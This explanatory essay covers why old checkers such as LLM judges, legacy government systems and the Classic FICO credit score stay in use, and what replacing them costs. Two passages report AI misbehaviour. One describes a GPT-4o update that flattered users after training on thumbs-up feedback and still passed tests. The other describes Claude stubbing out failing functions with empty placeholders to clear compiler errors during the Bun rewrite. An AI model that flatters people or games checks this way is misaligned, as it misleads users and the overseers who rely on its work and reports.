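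The same formula applies to the three rows of the insurer's table. With the old drafter, the checker's verdicts could make each human-marked letter as useful as up to 3.5 without them. That figure falls to about 2.3 with the better drafter, and to 1.3 once the checker passes half of the bad letters. At that point the checker still agrees with the truth on 90.5 per cent of letters, slightly more than the 90 per cent that the drafter gets right. Most of the benefit has therefore gone before the theorem's condition applies. The insurer is even worse off because it has no recent human marks with which to correct the verdicts.

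An outdated judge can also rank better models in the wrong order. If several new models are right on every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, they differ only on the questions it gets wrong. A better model disagrees with the judge on more of those questions and loses marks for being correct, so the judge ranks the new models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Real models don't overlap so neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rank ten leading models of 2024 on a broad knowledge test, the ranking was badly out of order.

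In their measurements on that test and on a chatbot benchmark, the judges' verdicts were worth less than the limit of two, a doubling of the human labels, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. A stronger judge raises the limit, from two to four if it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. An organisation therefore has a reason to upgrade its judge if a clearly better one exists. A developer testing the best model in the world has no better judge available, so it needs people whichever model it uses as the judge.

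The theorem concerns estimates of a model's overall quality from random samples, not the decision to block a particular letter. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so its limit does not apply to Lean or to a simple program that looks up policy clauses. It may also not apply to a specialised judge with plenty of training data.

### A fault that no test measured

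A checker can also miss an important fault because nobody asked it to look for it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

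OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

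Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. It gave the test results and the user trial more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the update.

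The trial with users could not have worked as an independent check. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the new training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well. Only human judgement, which used neither the scores nor the thumbs feedback, picked up the problem.

Supporters of established checkers have a good reply to this case. OpenAI needed an additional test, because its tests of mathematics, coding and safety were not out of date and newer versions of them would not have revealed the flattery. It announced that it would add a test for sycophancy to its release process, and it decided that behavioural problems could block a release even when the other figures looked good. Adding a test also keeps an organisation's old results comparable. The insurer could put a second check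 beside the 2024 model if its new drafting system started to flatter customers.

Every extra test can block good work. If the insurer's second check also rejected 5 per cent of good letters, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, the two together would reject almost 10 per cent. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can write a test for it, and OpenAI acted only after the update had reached the public.

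An added test for flattery also does not help with faults that the existing checker looks for but misses. The 2024 model already checks letters for accuracy, yet it passes half of the bad ones in the last row of the table. The insurer needs a checker that can recognise those letters, either as a replacement for the old model or alongside it.

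## Why old software stays in use, and whether AI changes that

Even if the insurer concludes that a newer model would do better than its 2024 checker, it may find the old model very hard to remove. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this kind of lock-in keeps an inferior technology in use, and engineers have found further causes of it inside machine-learning systems. Almost all the evidence comes from ordinary software and older machines, not from AI checkers.

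### How an early choice becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer also gains from every earlier buyer of the same technology, because a popular product attracts training, spare parts and improvements. Economists call this increasing returns. For a buyer who naturally prefers A, the two choices are worth:

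A: a + r × (earlier buyers of A)

B: b + r × (earlier buyers of B)

Here a and b are what A and B would be worth to her without any other users, and r is the value each earlier buyer adds. She chooses B despite preferring A once B's lead exceeds (a − b)/r. If A suits her better by 10 and each earlier buyer adds 0.5, B needs a lead of more than 20. Beyond that point both kinds of buyer choose B, so its lead can only grow. Arthur proved that random arrivals eventually give one technology such a lead. The winner depends on who happened to arrive early, which economists call path dependence.

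The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everybody chooses A. After 100 buyers, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if the same people had chosen it. The next buyer, choosing alone, still picks A, because B has no users and is worth only 4.

Paul David told the best-known story of this kind in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars of early machines from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The layout stayed even after better machines solved the jamming. David cited US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists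 within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed, and pointed to a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in 1956, which found no gain large enough to justify retraining. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they argued that persistence is wasteful only if people keep an inferior technology when they know of a better one and the gain from switching would exceed the cost. An early choice can last without harming anyone. It can also look like a mistake today but have been sensible at the time, and reversing it may cost more than it would gain. They expect wasteful persistence to be rare, because anyone who can arrange the switch can take a share of the gain.

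Their argument is weaker when the gain goes to people who have no say in the decision. Suppose switching would cost the insurer $300,000 in retesting, new thresholds and a new contract with the drafting firm. Each month, the better checker would save the insurer $5,000 in handlers' time and save customers $20,000 worth of time spent disputing wrong letters. Over two years the savings come to $600,000, twice the cost, but the insurer's share is only $120,000, so it keeps the old model. A company selling the newer model might offer to pay for the retesting, but it could hardly collect a contribution from thousands of customers, many of whom don't know their letter was wrong.

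Arthur's increasing returns also apply to some checkers more than others. The insurer gains little if other insurers use the same model, so its ties to the model come mostly from its own thresholds and records. A checker that a whole industry shares, such as the credit score behind US mortgages, is much more like the keyboard, because each user benefits when others use it too.

### Users that nobody knows about

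The $300,000 estimate assumes that the insurer knows everything that depends on its checker. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warns that a model's owners often don't know this. It describes "undeclared consumers", which are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. These systems usually get the output from a log or a shared file. Engineers working to a deadline take the most convenient signal they can find, such as a score that another model has already produced.

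The insurer's marketing team might have noticed in the archive of letter scores that customers whose letters scored badly tend to leave, and started offering a renewal discount to anyone whose letter scored below 75. If a new checker then scored the same letters seven points higher, fewer customers would get the discount and more would leave. The people who installed the checker would not know about the discount, and marketing would have no reason to suspect the checker.

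A better model can make the whole system worse. Suppose the 2024 model scores letters about storm damage eight points too low, and the team that routes letters has written a small program to add eight points to those scores. The insurer then replaces the model with one that lacks this bias. The program still adds eight points, so a storm letter that deserves 72 now reaches the threshold of 80. Sculley and colleagues call such a chain of fixes a correction cascade and warn that it can end in a deadlock, in which improving any single part makes the overall result worse.

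A checker is also harder to replace when other models learn from its scores, a problem the Google engineers call entanglement. A fraud detector trained on the letter score and six other signals learns how much weight to give each one in combination with the rest. If the letter score changes, the best weights for the other six change too, and the insurer has to retrain and retest a detector it did not otherwise want to change.

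Sculley and colleagues drew on experience and did not count cases, so their paper explains how hidden dependence arises but not how often. The problem is also familiar outside machine learning. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, describes old software projects in which other teams rely on behaviour that the code does not record. Access controls would prevent much of this, but an organisation has to introduce them before undeclared consumers start using the system.

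### Decades-old systems in government

Governments publish some of the best records of old software that stays in use. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies have typically reported spending about 80 per cent of this on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share does not measure lock-in, because modern systems need maintenance too.

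GAO also identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old and supported work such as health care and tax processing. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. GAO had listed ten such systems in June 2019, and agencies had finished modernising three of them by February 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to need another decade for its system, and the Department of Homeland Security had set no date, as FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* reported.

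GAO deliberately selected the worst cases. It asked 24 agencies to each name the three old systems that most needed modernising, and received 69. It then scored them on 16 attributes, including age, security risk and operating cost, and picked those with the highest scores. The list shows that software can stay in use for half a century, but not how common lock-in is. The follow-up to the 2019 list is a little more informative because GAO chose the ten systems first and counted the completed projects afterwards, but it still measures progress on the hardest cases.

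The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that legacy technology made up 28 per cent of central government systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. This is a rough measure of how common old systems are, though replacements for some of them may already be on the way.

High switching costs only partly explain the American cases. GAO checked each agency's plan for milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had complete plans, and two had none. Nearly a decade earlier, GAO had recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, direct them to identify the systems that needed modernising. The office had not done so by July 2025, and Congress had not stepped in by February 2026. Liebowitz and Margolis assume that somebody is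 looking for gains from a switch, but these agencies may have had nobody assigned to do that.

### The TSB migration of April 2018

Replacing a system can do more damage than keeping it. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer platform. The platform was stable, and TSB's contract allowed the bank to use it until 2024, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the UK banking regulator fined TSB. TSB still wanted to leave because the contract would eventually end, and because it hoped to save money and make changes on its own timetable.

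The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in March 2015 and planned to move it to Sabadell's platform, Proteo, by the end of 2017. Proteo worked in Spain but needed extensive changes for Britain. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new version, although it had no experience of managing British subcontractors.

TSB chose the launch date first and planned backwards from it. The first date was November 5, 2017, which the bank later acknowledged had been "based on very little information". When the project fell behind, TSB publicly promised to migrate in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved the revised plan. That plan gave testing a large role, but the project soon fell behind again, and the bank departed from the plan in order to stay on schedule.

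One important departure came in the weeks before the launch, when TSB accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one of the new platform's two data centres. The platform would run in both at once, so that customers could still use the bank if one failed, and TSB had planned to test them together. Staff made this decision informally, without recording it or referring it to senior managers, because they saw it as a technical matter with no risk. The final test report arrived on the afternoon of April 17, 2018. The board met the next day to consider a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead.

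TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of April 20 to 22, with no practical way back to the Lloyds platform. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. Errors in how the two data centres worked together broke customers' online sessions, and testing both centres might have revealed some of these errors. The failure left up to 1.9 million customers unable to bank online and cost TSB £330 million, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). Some customers could not bank online for several weeks, and normal service returned only in December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, as the Bank of England announced, and later fined its former chief information officer personally for not looking hard enough into SABIS's readiness before he reassured the board.

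The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB's board and concluded that the platform could not yet support all of the bank's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it, Credit Strategy reported. According to Computer Weekly, IBM contrasted the launch with another bank's move. Engineers there ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the faults, and the bank then opened the new platform to staff and small groups of customers before everyone else.

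TSB is as extreme a case as GAO's 11 systems, so it doesn't show how often replacements fail. But it does undermine the assumption that keeping an old system is the greater risk. TSB could have stayed on a working platform for six more years, but it moved irreversibly to one it had never tested under the conditions in which customers would use it.

### Rewrites by AI agents in 2026

Both the federal backlog and the TSB failure date from a time when people wrote nearly all the code. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a product from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). By late 2026 several large companies had carried out such rewrites with AI agents, and two had published detailed costs.

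Bun is a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose rules prevent many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Without AI, he writes, the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig. The cost of labour had locked Bun into Zig, and AI lowered that cost enough to make the switch practical.

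Sumner had Claude first write a guide to converting Zig patterns into Rust and try it on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults, seeing the changed code but not the writer's reasoning. The copies then worked through about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. At one stage Claude started replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which removed the errors without fixing their causes. Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions.

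The decisive check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on both versions. It contained about 60,000 tests, with more than a million individual checks. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test had passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary line of code was inside a safety check that Rust, by design, left out of the version users received.

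GitHub, the Microsoft-owned host of many of the world's software projects, moved the program behind its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. Engineer's Codex puts the cost of the models at around $120,000 and Toub's own time at about three weeks. Toub estimated that the work would have taken a whole team a year or two. The engineers replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, which avoided a single switchover like TSB's. Colleagues also reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no person read all 800,000 lines.

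Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's broad conclusion from Bun: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." Hashimoto seems to be right about projects like these two. But both accounts come from people whose employers sell the agents they used. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and Toub works for Microsoft. Both programs are also young, and people who understand them still work on them. By contrast, the US Treasury's two systems on GAO's list are 51 and 59 years old, and fewer and fewer people know the languages they are written in. Engineer's Codex notes that an old program can serve as the specification for its replacement, but that agents miss its hidden behaviour. Anthropic tells customers in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* that agents can finish the code in months, but that the pace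 of a project still depends on managing the change.

The test suite used in the Bun rewrite was itself an old checker, made of ordinary software, and it was the one part Sumner had to keep. As agents make it cheaper to rewrite everything else, organisations may change their systems more often and rely more heavily on their existing checks.

### When the old verdicts are the only test

The insurer needs very little new code to change its checker. An engineer could enter the name of a newer model in a settings file within a minute. Making code easier to write therefore removes only a small part of the work of switching, most of which involves retesting, thresholds, records and contracts.

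Agents can still help with some of that. They can search the insurer's programs for anything that reads the scores and adapt what they find, which makes undeclared consumers less of an obstacle than they were in 2015. They can also draft a new compliance manual. Rescoring two years of archived letters would cost only $4,800, at 2 cents each for 240,000 letters. But a search of the code won't show that a director judges the claims department by its monthly pass rate, and the drafting firm still has to agree to a new basis for its fees.

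The lessons of TSB apply to a checker in a milder form, because the insurer can switch back to the 2024 model by changing a setting while the provider still serves it. It can't recall letters already sent, but it can follow GitHub's example and move one kind of letter at a time to the new model. The sixty-year lifespans on GAO's list are a poor guide to how long the insurer can keep its model. An agency that owns its software can run it for as long as the machines work, but the insurer rents its model and will lose it on the provider's shutdown date.

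The insurer lacks Bun's most important advantage, a set of tests that specified the right result for each input, whichever version was running. Without recent human marks, its only large record of right and wrong letters is the old model's verdicts. It could use those as a test suite and require a new checker to reproduce them. Anthropic describes a similar approach to a code migration, in which an engineer who had no suite like Bun's compared the old and new programs in seven realistic scenarios and treated any difference as a bug. That rule makes sense for a translation, which is supposed to preserve behaviour, but the insurer wants a new checker because some of the old verdicts are wrong.

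In the earlier example of 1,000 letters from the new drafting system, the 2024 model makes 95 mistakes, blocking 45 good letters and passing 50 bad ones. Suppose the insurer accepts a replacement only if it agrees with the old model on at least 95 per cent of letters, and compares two candidates. One makes no mistakes, and the other repeats all 95 of the old model's mistakes and adds 40 of its own.

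| | Wrong verdicts | Agreement with the 2024 model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 95 | 100% | – |
| Perfect checker | 0 | 90.5% | Rejected |
| Flawed imitation | 135 | 96% | Accepted |

The test rejects the perfect checker and accepts one worse than the model it replaces. The insurer would then be locked in to the old model's mistakes even after replacing it.

Organisations that can define a right answer without the old checker are much better placed to replace it. Texas has fresh human marks, and Lean's developers have the rules of the logic. The insurer has an independent standard only for the parts of its task that an ordinary program can check. An agent could rewrite such a program as safely as Claude rewrote Bun, if the program had good tests.

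A technique from code migration helps with the rest. Anthropic advises engineers to confirm that their tests fail on deliberately broken code before relying on them. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for Claude Code that plants such defects automatically. The insurer could take letters that its handlers have confirmed as correct, change a sum or misstate a policy condition, and see whether the new model blocks them. Whoever planted the mistake knows the right verdict without consulting the 2024 model. But this tests only for the kinds of mistake that staff think of planting, and the newer drafting system may make subtle errors of other kinds.

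The insurer needs people to read real letters to find those errors, though it can use the old model's verdicts to choose which letters they read first. The perfect checker disagrees with the 2024 model on 95 letters. A handler who spent ten minutes on each could review them all in about two working days and would find the new model right every time. With an ordinary replacement, the handler would find mistakes by both models but would miss the bad letters that both had passed.

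## Classic FICO: one old credit score as gatekeeper to US mortgages

Classic FICO, the credit score behind most US mortgages, is an unusually well-documented case of one old checker shared by a whole industry. For nearly 30 years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, required scores from this one model. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two newer models in October 2022, but Classic FICO is now due to stay in use until September 2028. All three models predict whether people will repay their debts, and none is a language model, so the case is only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

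### How the score affects a loan

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep records of how Americans repay what they borrow. Fair Isaac, the company known as FICO, supplies models that turn each bureau's record into a score from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning a lower risk of default. The score depends partly on whether the person has paid on time, how much of their available credit they are using, and how long they have had credit. Classic FICO, a group of models that FICO has described as "20-plus year old", uses a single snapshot of these records and leaves out rent.

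Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, rather than lending to home buyers themselves, and pool them into securities for investors. A lender that wants to sell them a loan has to follow their selling guides, and the guides specified Classic FICO. Path dependence here came from that rule, because a lender that preferred another score could not use it instead when selling them a loan.

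According to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), the lender reduces the bureaus' scores to one number by taking the middle of each borrower's three scores, then the lowest of those middle scores. If one partner in a couple has scores of 731, 712 and 698 and the other has 668, 655 and 640, the middle scores are 712 and 655, and the lender uses 655 for the loan.

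The companies generally refused loans whose borrowers scored below 620. For the rest, they charged an upfront fee, known as a loan-level price adjustment, that depended on the score band. They also published the score with each loan's data so that investors could estimate how many borrowers would default.

Classic FICO has already lost part of this role. Both companies' underwriting software now considers rent and payment trends separately from the score, and in November 2025 Fannie Mae removed the minimum score for applications that go through its software. The score still affects the fee and matters to investors.

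### What the newer models add

VantageScore 4.0 comes from a company that the three bureaus own jointly. FICO 10T is FICO's own successor to Classic FICO. Both use trended data, which record how a person's balances have changed over time. For example, two people might each owe $5,000 on their credit cards, but a year ago one owed $9,000 and the other owed $1,000. Trended data make it possible to distinguish the person whose debt is shrinking from the one whose debt is growing. Both models also count rent payments if these appear in the bureaus' records.

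VantageScore's *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026) estimates that the company's model can score 33 million adults whom the two FICO models usually cannot, and that nearly 5 million of them are creditworthy. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* replies that both companies have the same data and that VantageScore reaches more people by applying looser criteria.

### From the first review to a retirement date

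The table follows the chronology in FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) and the companies' playbook, except for the last row, which comes from Baynes's *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | FHFA and the two companies begin work on a new score requirement |
| 2018 | Congress requires FHFA to set up a process for validating credit scores |
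| November 2020 | FHFA announces that the companies have validated Classic FICO |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 and plans to require both on every loan |
| January 2025 | FHFA postpones the change, then due in late 2025, without a new date |
| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 22, 2026 | VantageScore 4.0 starts with a limited group of lenders |
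| September 9, 2026 | All approved lenders gain access to VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 30, 2026 | The companies align their fees for the two scores |
| November 24, 2026 | FHFA sets target dates for FICO 10T and for Classic FICO's retirement |

At the start of October 2026, lenders could not yet use FICO 10T for loans sold to the two companies, and Classic FICO had no retirement date. Under the November plan, a FICO 10T pilot begins in December 2027, followed by a limited rollout in April 2028. All lenders gain access in September 2028, when Classic FICO is due to be retired. FHFA warns that these dates may change (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, a separate agency that insures mortgages, will accept both newer models from January 1, 2027.

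Lenders have shown interest in VantageScore, an alternative to Classic FICO. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software carried a VantageScore 4.0 score in September 2026. Lenders can obtain both scores for the same application, so the figure does not show how many loans relied on VantageScore. *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that VantageScore had launched version 5.0 by July 2026. Most lenders could not yet use version 4.0 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when version 5.0 launched.

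### What held up the change

Investors wanted to know how the new scores would have performed on past loans, which meant calculating scores for millions of earlier borrowers and comparing them with what those borrowers later paid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published such a history for VantageScore 4.0 in July 2024. Two months earlier, five trade groups had warned in a letter, the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Release of Historical Credit Score Data* (2024), that the planned data would be insufficient. The history for FICO 10T took two years longer, largely because Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FICO did not agree terms for its release until December 2025. In *FICO's Secret Vaporware* (2026), the rival company VantageScore accused FICO of keeping the data secret.

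The companies also had to set fees. On July 8, 2025, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 "effective today". But there was still no fee table for it, and the selling guides published that November still required Classic FICO, as Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* reported. No lender could use it until nine months after the announcement.

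Letting lenders choose a score for each loan makes the fees harder to set. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, told Once's publication about borrowers with a FICO score of around 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that can save them thousands of dollars. If lenders always submit the more favourable score, the loans in each band become riskier even if both scores are equally good. Suppose a high-score band contains these borrowers:

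| Borrowers | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| High on both scores | 1,000 | 15 |
| High on Classic FICO only | 500 | 15 |
| High on VantageScore only | 500 | 15 |

With either score alone, the band holds 1,500 borrowers and 30 defaults, a rate of 2 per cent. If lenders can choose which score to use, it holds all 2,000 borrowers and 45 defaults, or 2.25 per cent. A fee based on the 2 per cent rate is then too low.

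Economists call this adverse selection. FHFA's original plan would have prevented it by requiring both scores on every loan. The agency gave this reason in 2022, according to documents described in National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026) summarises earlier work by their actuarial firm, Milliman, which found that letting lenders choose the score under the existing fees would force the companies to charge more. VantageScore objects in *Milliman Misleads* that Milliman wrongly assumed the old fee tables would apply to the new score. That objection weakened in September 2026, when the companies aligned the fees for both scores, although they also adjusted the fees.

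Other firms had built Classic FICO into their own calculations. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that in June 2026, participants in the securities market were still working out how the new scores compared with the old one, or setting temporary rating policies until they had more data. The rules for private mortgage insurers also refer to credit scores, and Once lists those rules among what still needs updating for FICO 10T.

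The 2025 policy caused less trouble with lenders' software than the original plan might have. In 2023 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published a new data format that could support several scores per loan. For the interim policy they kept the one-score requirement and added a code to identify VantageScore loans. Even this smaller change required Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, lenders and outside software suppliers to update their systems. Sinnock (2026) noted in *Pulte moves give whole loan sellers reason to act on VS4* that many lenders might not yet have been able to respond fully when Pulte opened VantageScore to everyone in September 2026.

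FICO objected to the 2025 policy because it admitted its rival, VantageScore, while FICO's best model had to wait. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, argued that the contest would be unfair to FICO and could drive it out of the market. VantageScore's supporters pointed to FICO's prices, which a lenders' trade group says rose by 700 per cent over three years. FICO replied that the bureaus own VantageScore and control both the data and the channel through which lenders buy scores.

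### How much more accurate the newer scores are

Most of the published comparisons come from the two companies or from researchers they have paid. The usual measures show how well a score separates people who later default from people who do not. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic is the largest gap, at any cutoff score, between the share of defaulters who score below the cutoff and the share of other borrowers who do. If 60 per cent of defaulters and 20 per cent of other borrowers score below 680, the gap at 680 is 40 percentage points. A simpler measure is the share of all defaults that occur among the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers.

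VantageScore 4.0 appears to have at most a small advantage over Classic FICO. VantageScore (2025) reported that its model caught 11.2 per cent more defaults among the riskiest borrowers and was 3.5 per cent better overall. Sichelman (2025) reports in *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, corrected two flaws in the method and found that the advantage largely disappeared. In its defence, VantageScore cited the institute's own recalculation, in which the riskiest tenth contained 32.9 per cent of defaults under VantageScore and 32.0 per cent under Classic FICO, a lead of only about 3 per cent. The Urban Institute, another think tank, put VantageScore 3.4 per cent ahead on similar measures, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back*.

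The evidence for FICO 10T is stronger, but FICO paid for much of it. The company's white paper reports a K-S statistic 18.8 per cent higher for 10T than for Classic FICO on a sample resembling loans from 2016 and 2017. FICO also estimates that lenders using 10T could approve up to 5 per cent more mortgages at the same risk, or cut delinquencies on new loans by up to 17 per cent.

The data released on July 1, 2026 let outsiders compare all three models on the same loans. Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana (2026) did so for 46 million mortgages in *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power*, which FICO commissioned. By FICO's account, FICO 10T beat VantageScore on every measure in every year. Its K-S lead was about 5 per cent without the pandemic years, more than 6 per cent with them and more than 8 per cent on the most recent loans.

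VantageScore had accused Milliman of leaving the pandemic years out of earlier work to make FICO 10T look better. But including those years increases FICO 10T's lead in the July figures. VantageScore's *Five Fatal Flaws* also objects that Milliman counted changes to a loan's terms as defaults. Milliman says it did so because lenders generally grant such changes only to borrowers in financial difficulty. Anyone can now rerun the comparison with a different definition of default.

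Rerunning the comparison cannot fix a problem in the data, which come almost entirely from loans that Classic FICO let through. Suppose 100 applicants would all default if they got a loan. Classic FICO and VantageScore each score 60 of them below 620, but only 40 people are in both groups. Lenders refuse the 60 whom Classic FICO scored below 620 and lend to the other 40. Of those 40 borrowers, VantageScore scored 20 below 620 and Classic FICO scored none. VantageScore therefore looks far better in the loan records, although each model caught 60 of the original 100.

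FICO argues that this effect inflates VantageScore's results against Classic FICO. The real distortion is smaller than in the example, because a score also ranks people above the cutoff. VantageScore complains that the same records leave out everyone Classic FICO could not score, so they cannot be used to test the claim about 5 million extra creditworthy borrowers. Both criticisms are sound, so the best data available cannot settle how much harm the old score has done.

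### Harmful lock-in or justified caution

The case that lock-in has been harmful starts with FHFA's own view that both newer models are more predictive than Classic FICO. Yet the regulator currently plans to retire the old score almost six years after approving the newer models. If FICO's figures are even roughly right, lenders have spent those years refusing some applicants who would have repaid and accepting others who would not. Those applicants had no say in the negotiations. Lenders also had to keep buying the required score as its price rose.

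Supporters of a slow transition can answer that a mistake could be very expensive. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the 11 Federal Home Loan Banks provide more than $8.5 trillion in funding, according to FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). The measured gain from VantageScore is small by comparison, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's software already took account of rent and payment trends. The historical data begin in April 2013, the earliest date from which all three bureaus have reliable trended data. They include the pandemic but not the 2008 housing crash, so nobody can use them to test the new scores on a similar collapse in house prices.

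The approval was also disputed. Weinstein, of the Progressive Policy Institute, writes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended in 2022 that FHFA approve only FICO 10T and reject VantageScore 4.0. FHFA approved both, and says both exceeded its thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity. In the Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Joint Trades Letter Requesting Data Analysis for Credit Scoring Initiative* (2025), trade groups were still asking the agency to release the analyses behind that decision. Investors had some reason to be wary of the change because they could not read the evidence for it.

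Caution explains the need for historical data, new fees and a gradual start, but not the length of the delay. More than three years passed between the approval of FICO 10T and the agreement to release its data. Analysts needed far less time to study the data. Milliman published its first analysis within a week of the release, using a method it had already used in May. FHFA also changed its plan from two scores per loan to a choice of one, so lenders and investors had to prepare for a different system.

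The later steps were perhaps too quick to test the score. The limited rollout began with 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*, and lasted less than five months. Milliman counts a default if a borrower falls 90 days behind within two years of taking out the loan, so by September almost none of the loans made during the rollout were old enough to test VantageScore's predictions. The rollout could reveal faults in software and procedures, which was its main stated purpose, but confidence in the predictions still depends on the older loans.

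The years lost to contracts and policy changes therefore seem better described as lock-in, while the time spent on retesting was needed to replace the score safely. An earlier agreement on data would have shortened the wait without adding risk for investors.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

An organisation that replaces an LLM judge can expect the same trouble with thresholds. Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2026) compared FICO 10T with VantageScore 4.0 on 46 million loans. The average scores were 763 and 765, with a correlation of 0.85, but only 51.8 per cent of the loans fell in the same fee band under both. The insurer could choose a new model with the same average score as the old one and still get different verdicts on many letters.

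Milliman also found that each score added information the other lacked. Among borrowers in the same FICO 10T range, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less, and the reverse was also true. FHFA's abandoned plan to collect both scores would have given lenders and investors more information than either alone. A second LLM judge may help in the same way if its mistakes differ from the first one's.

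Mortgage lending also has the problem of filtered data. If the insurer tested a new model only on letters that the 2024 model had passed, the test would leave out everything the old model had caught and make it look worse than it is. The insurer can avoid this because its handlers read the blocked letters. A mortgage lender can't check its rejections this way, because someone who never gets a loan never shows whether they would have repaid it. Lenders can therefore detect false acceptances but not false rejections, the opposite of the insurer's position.

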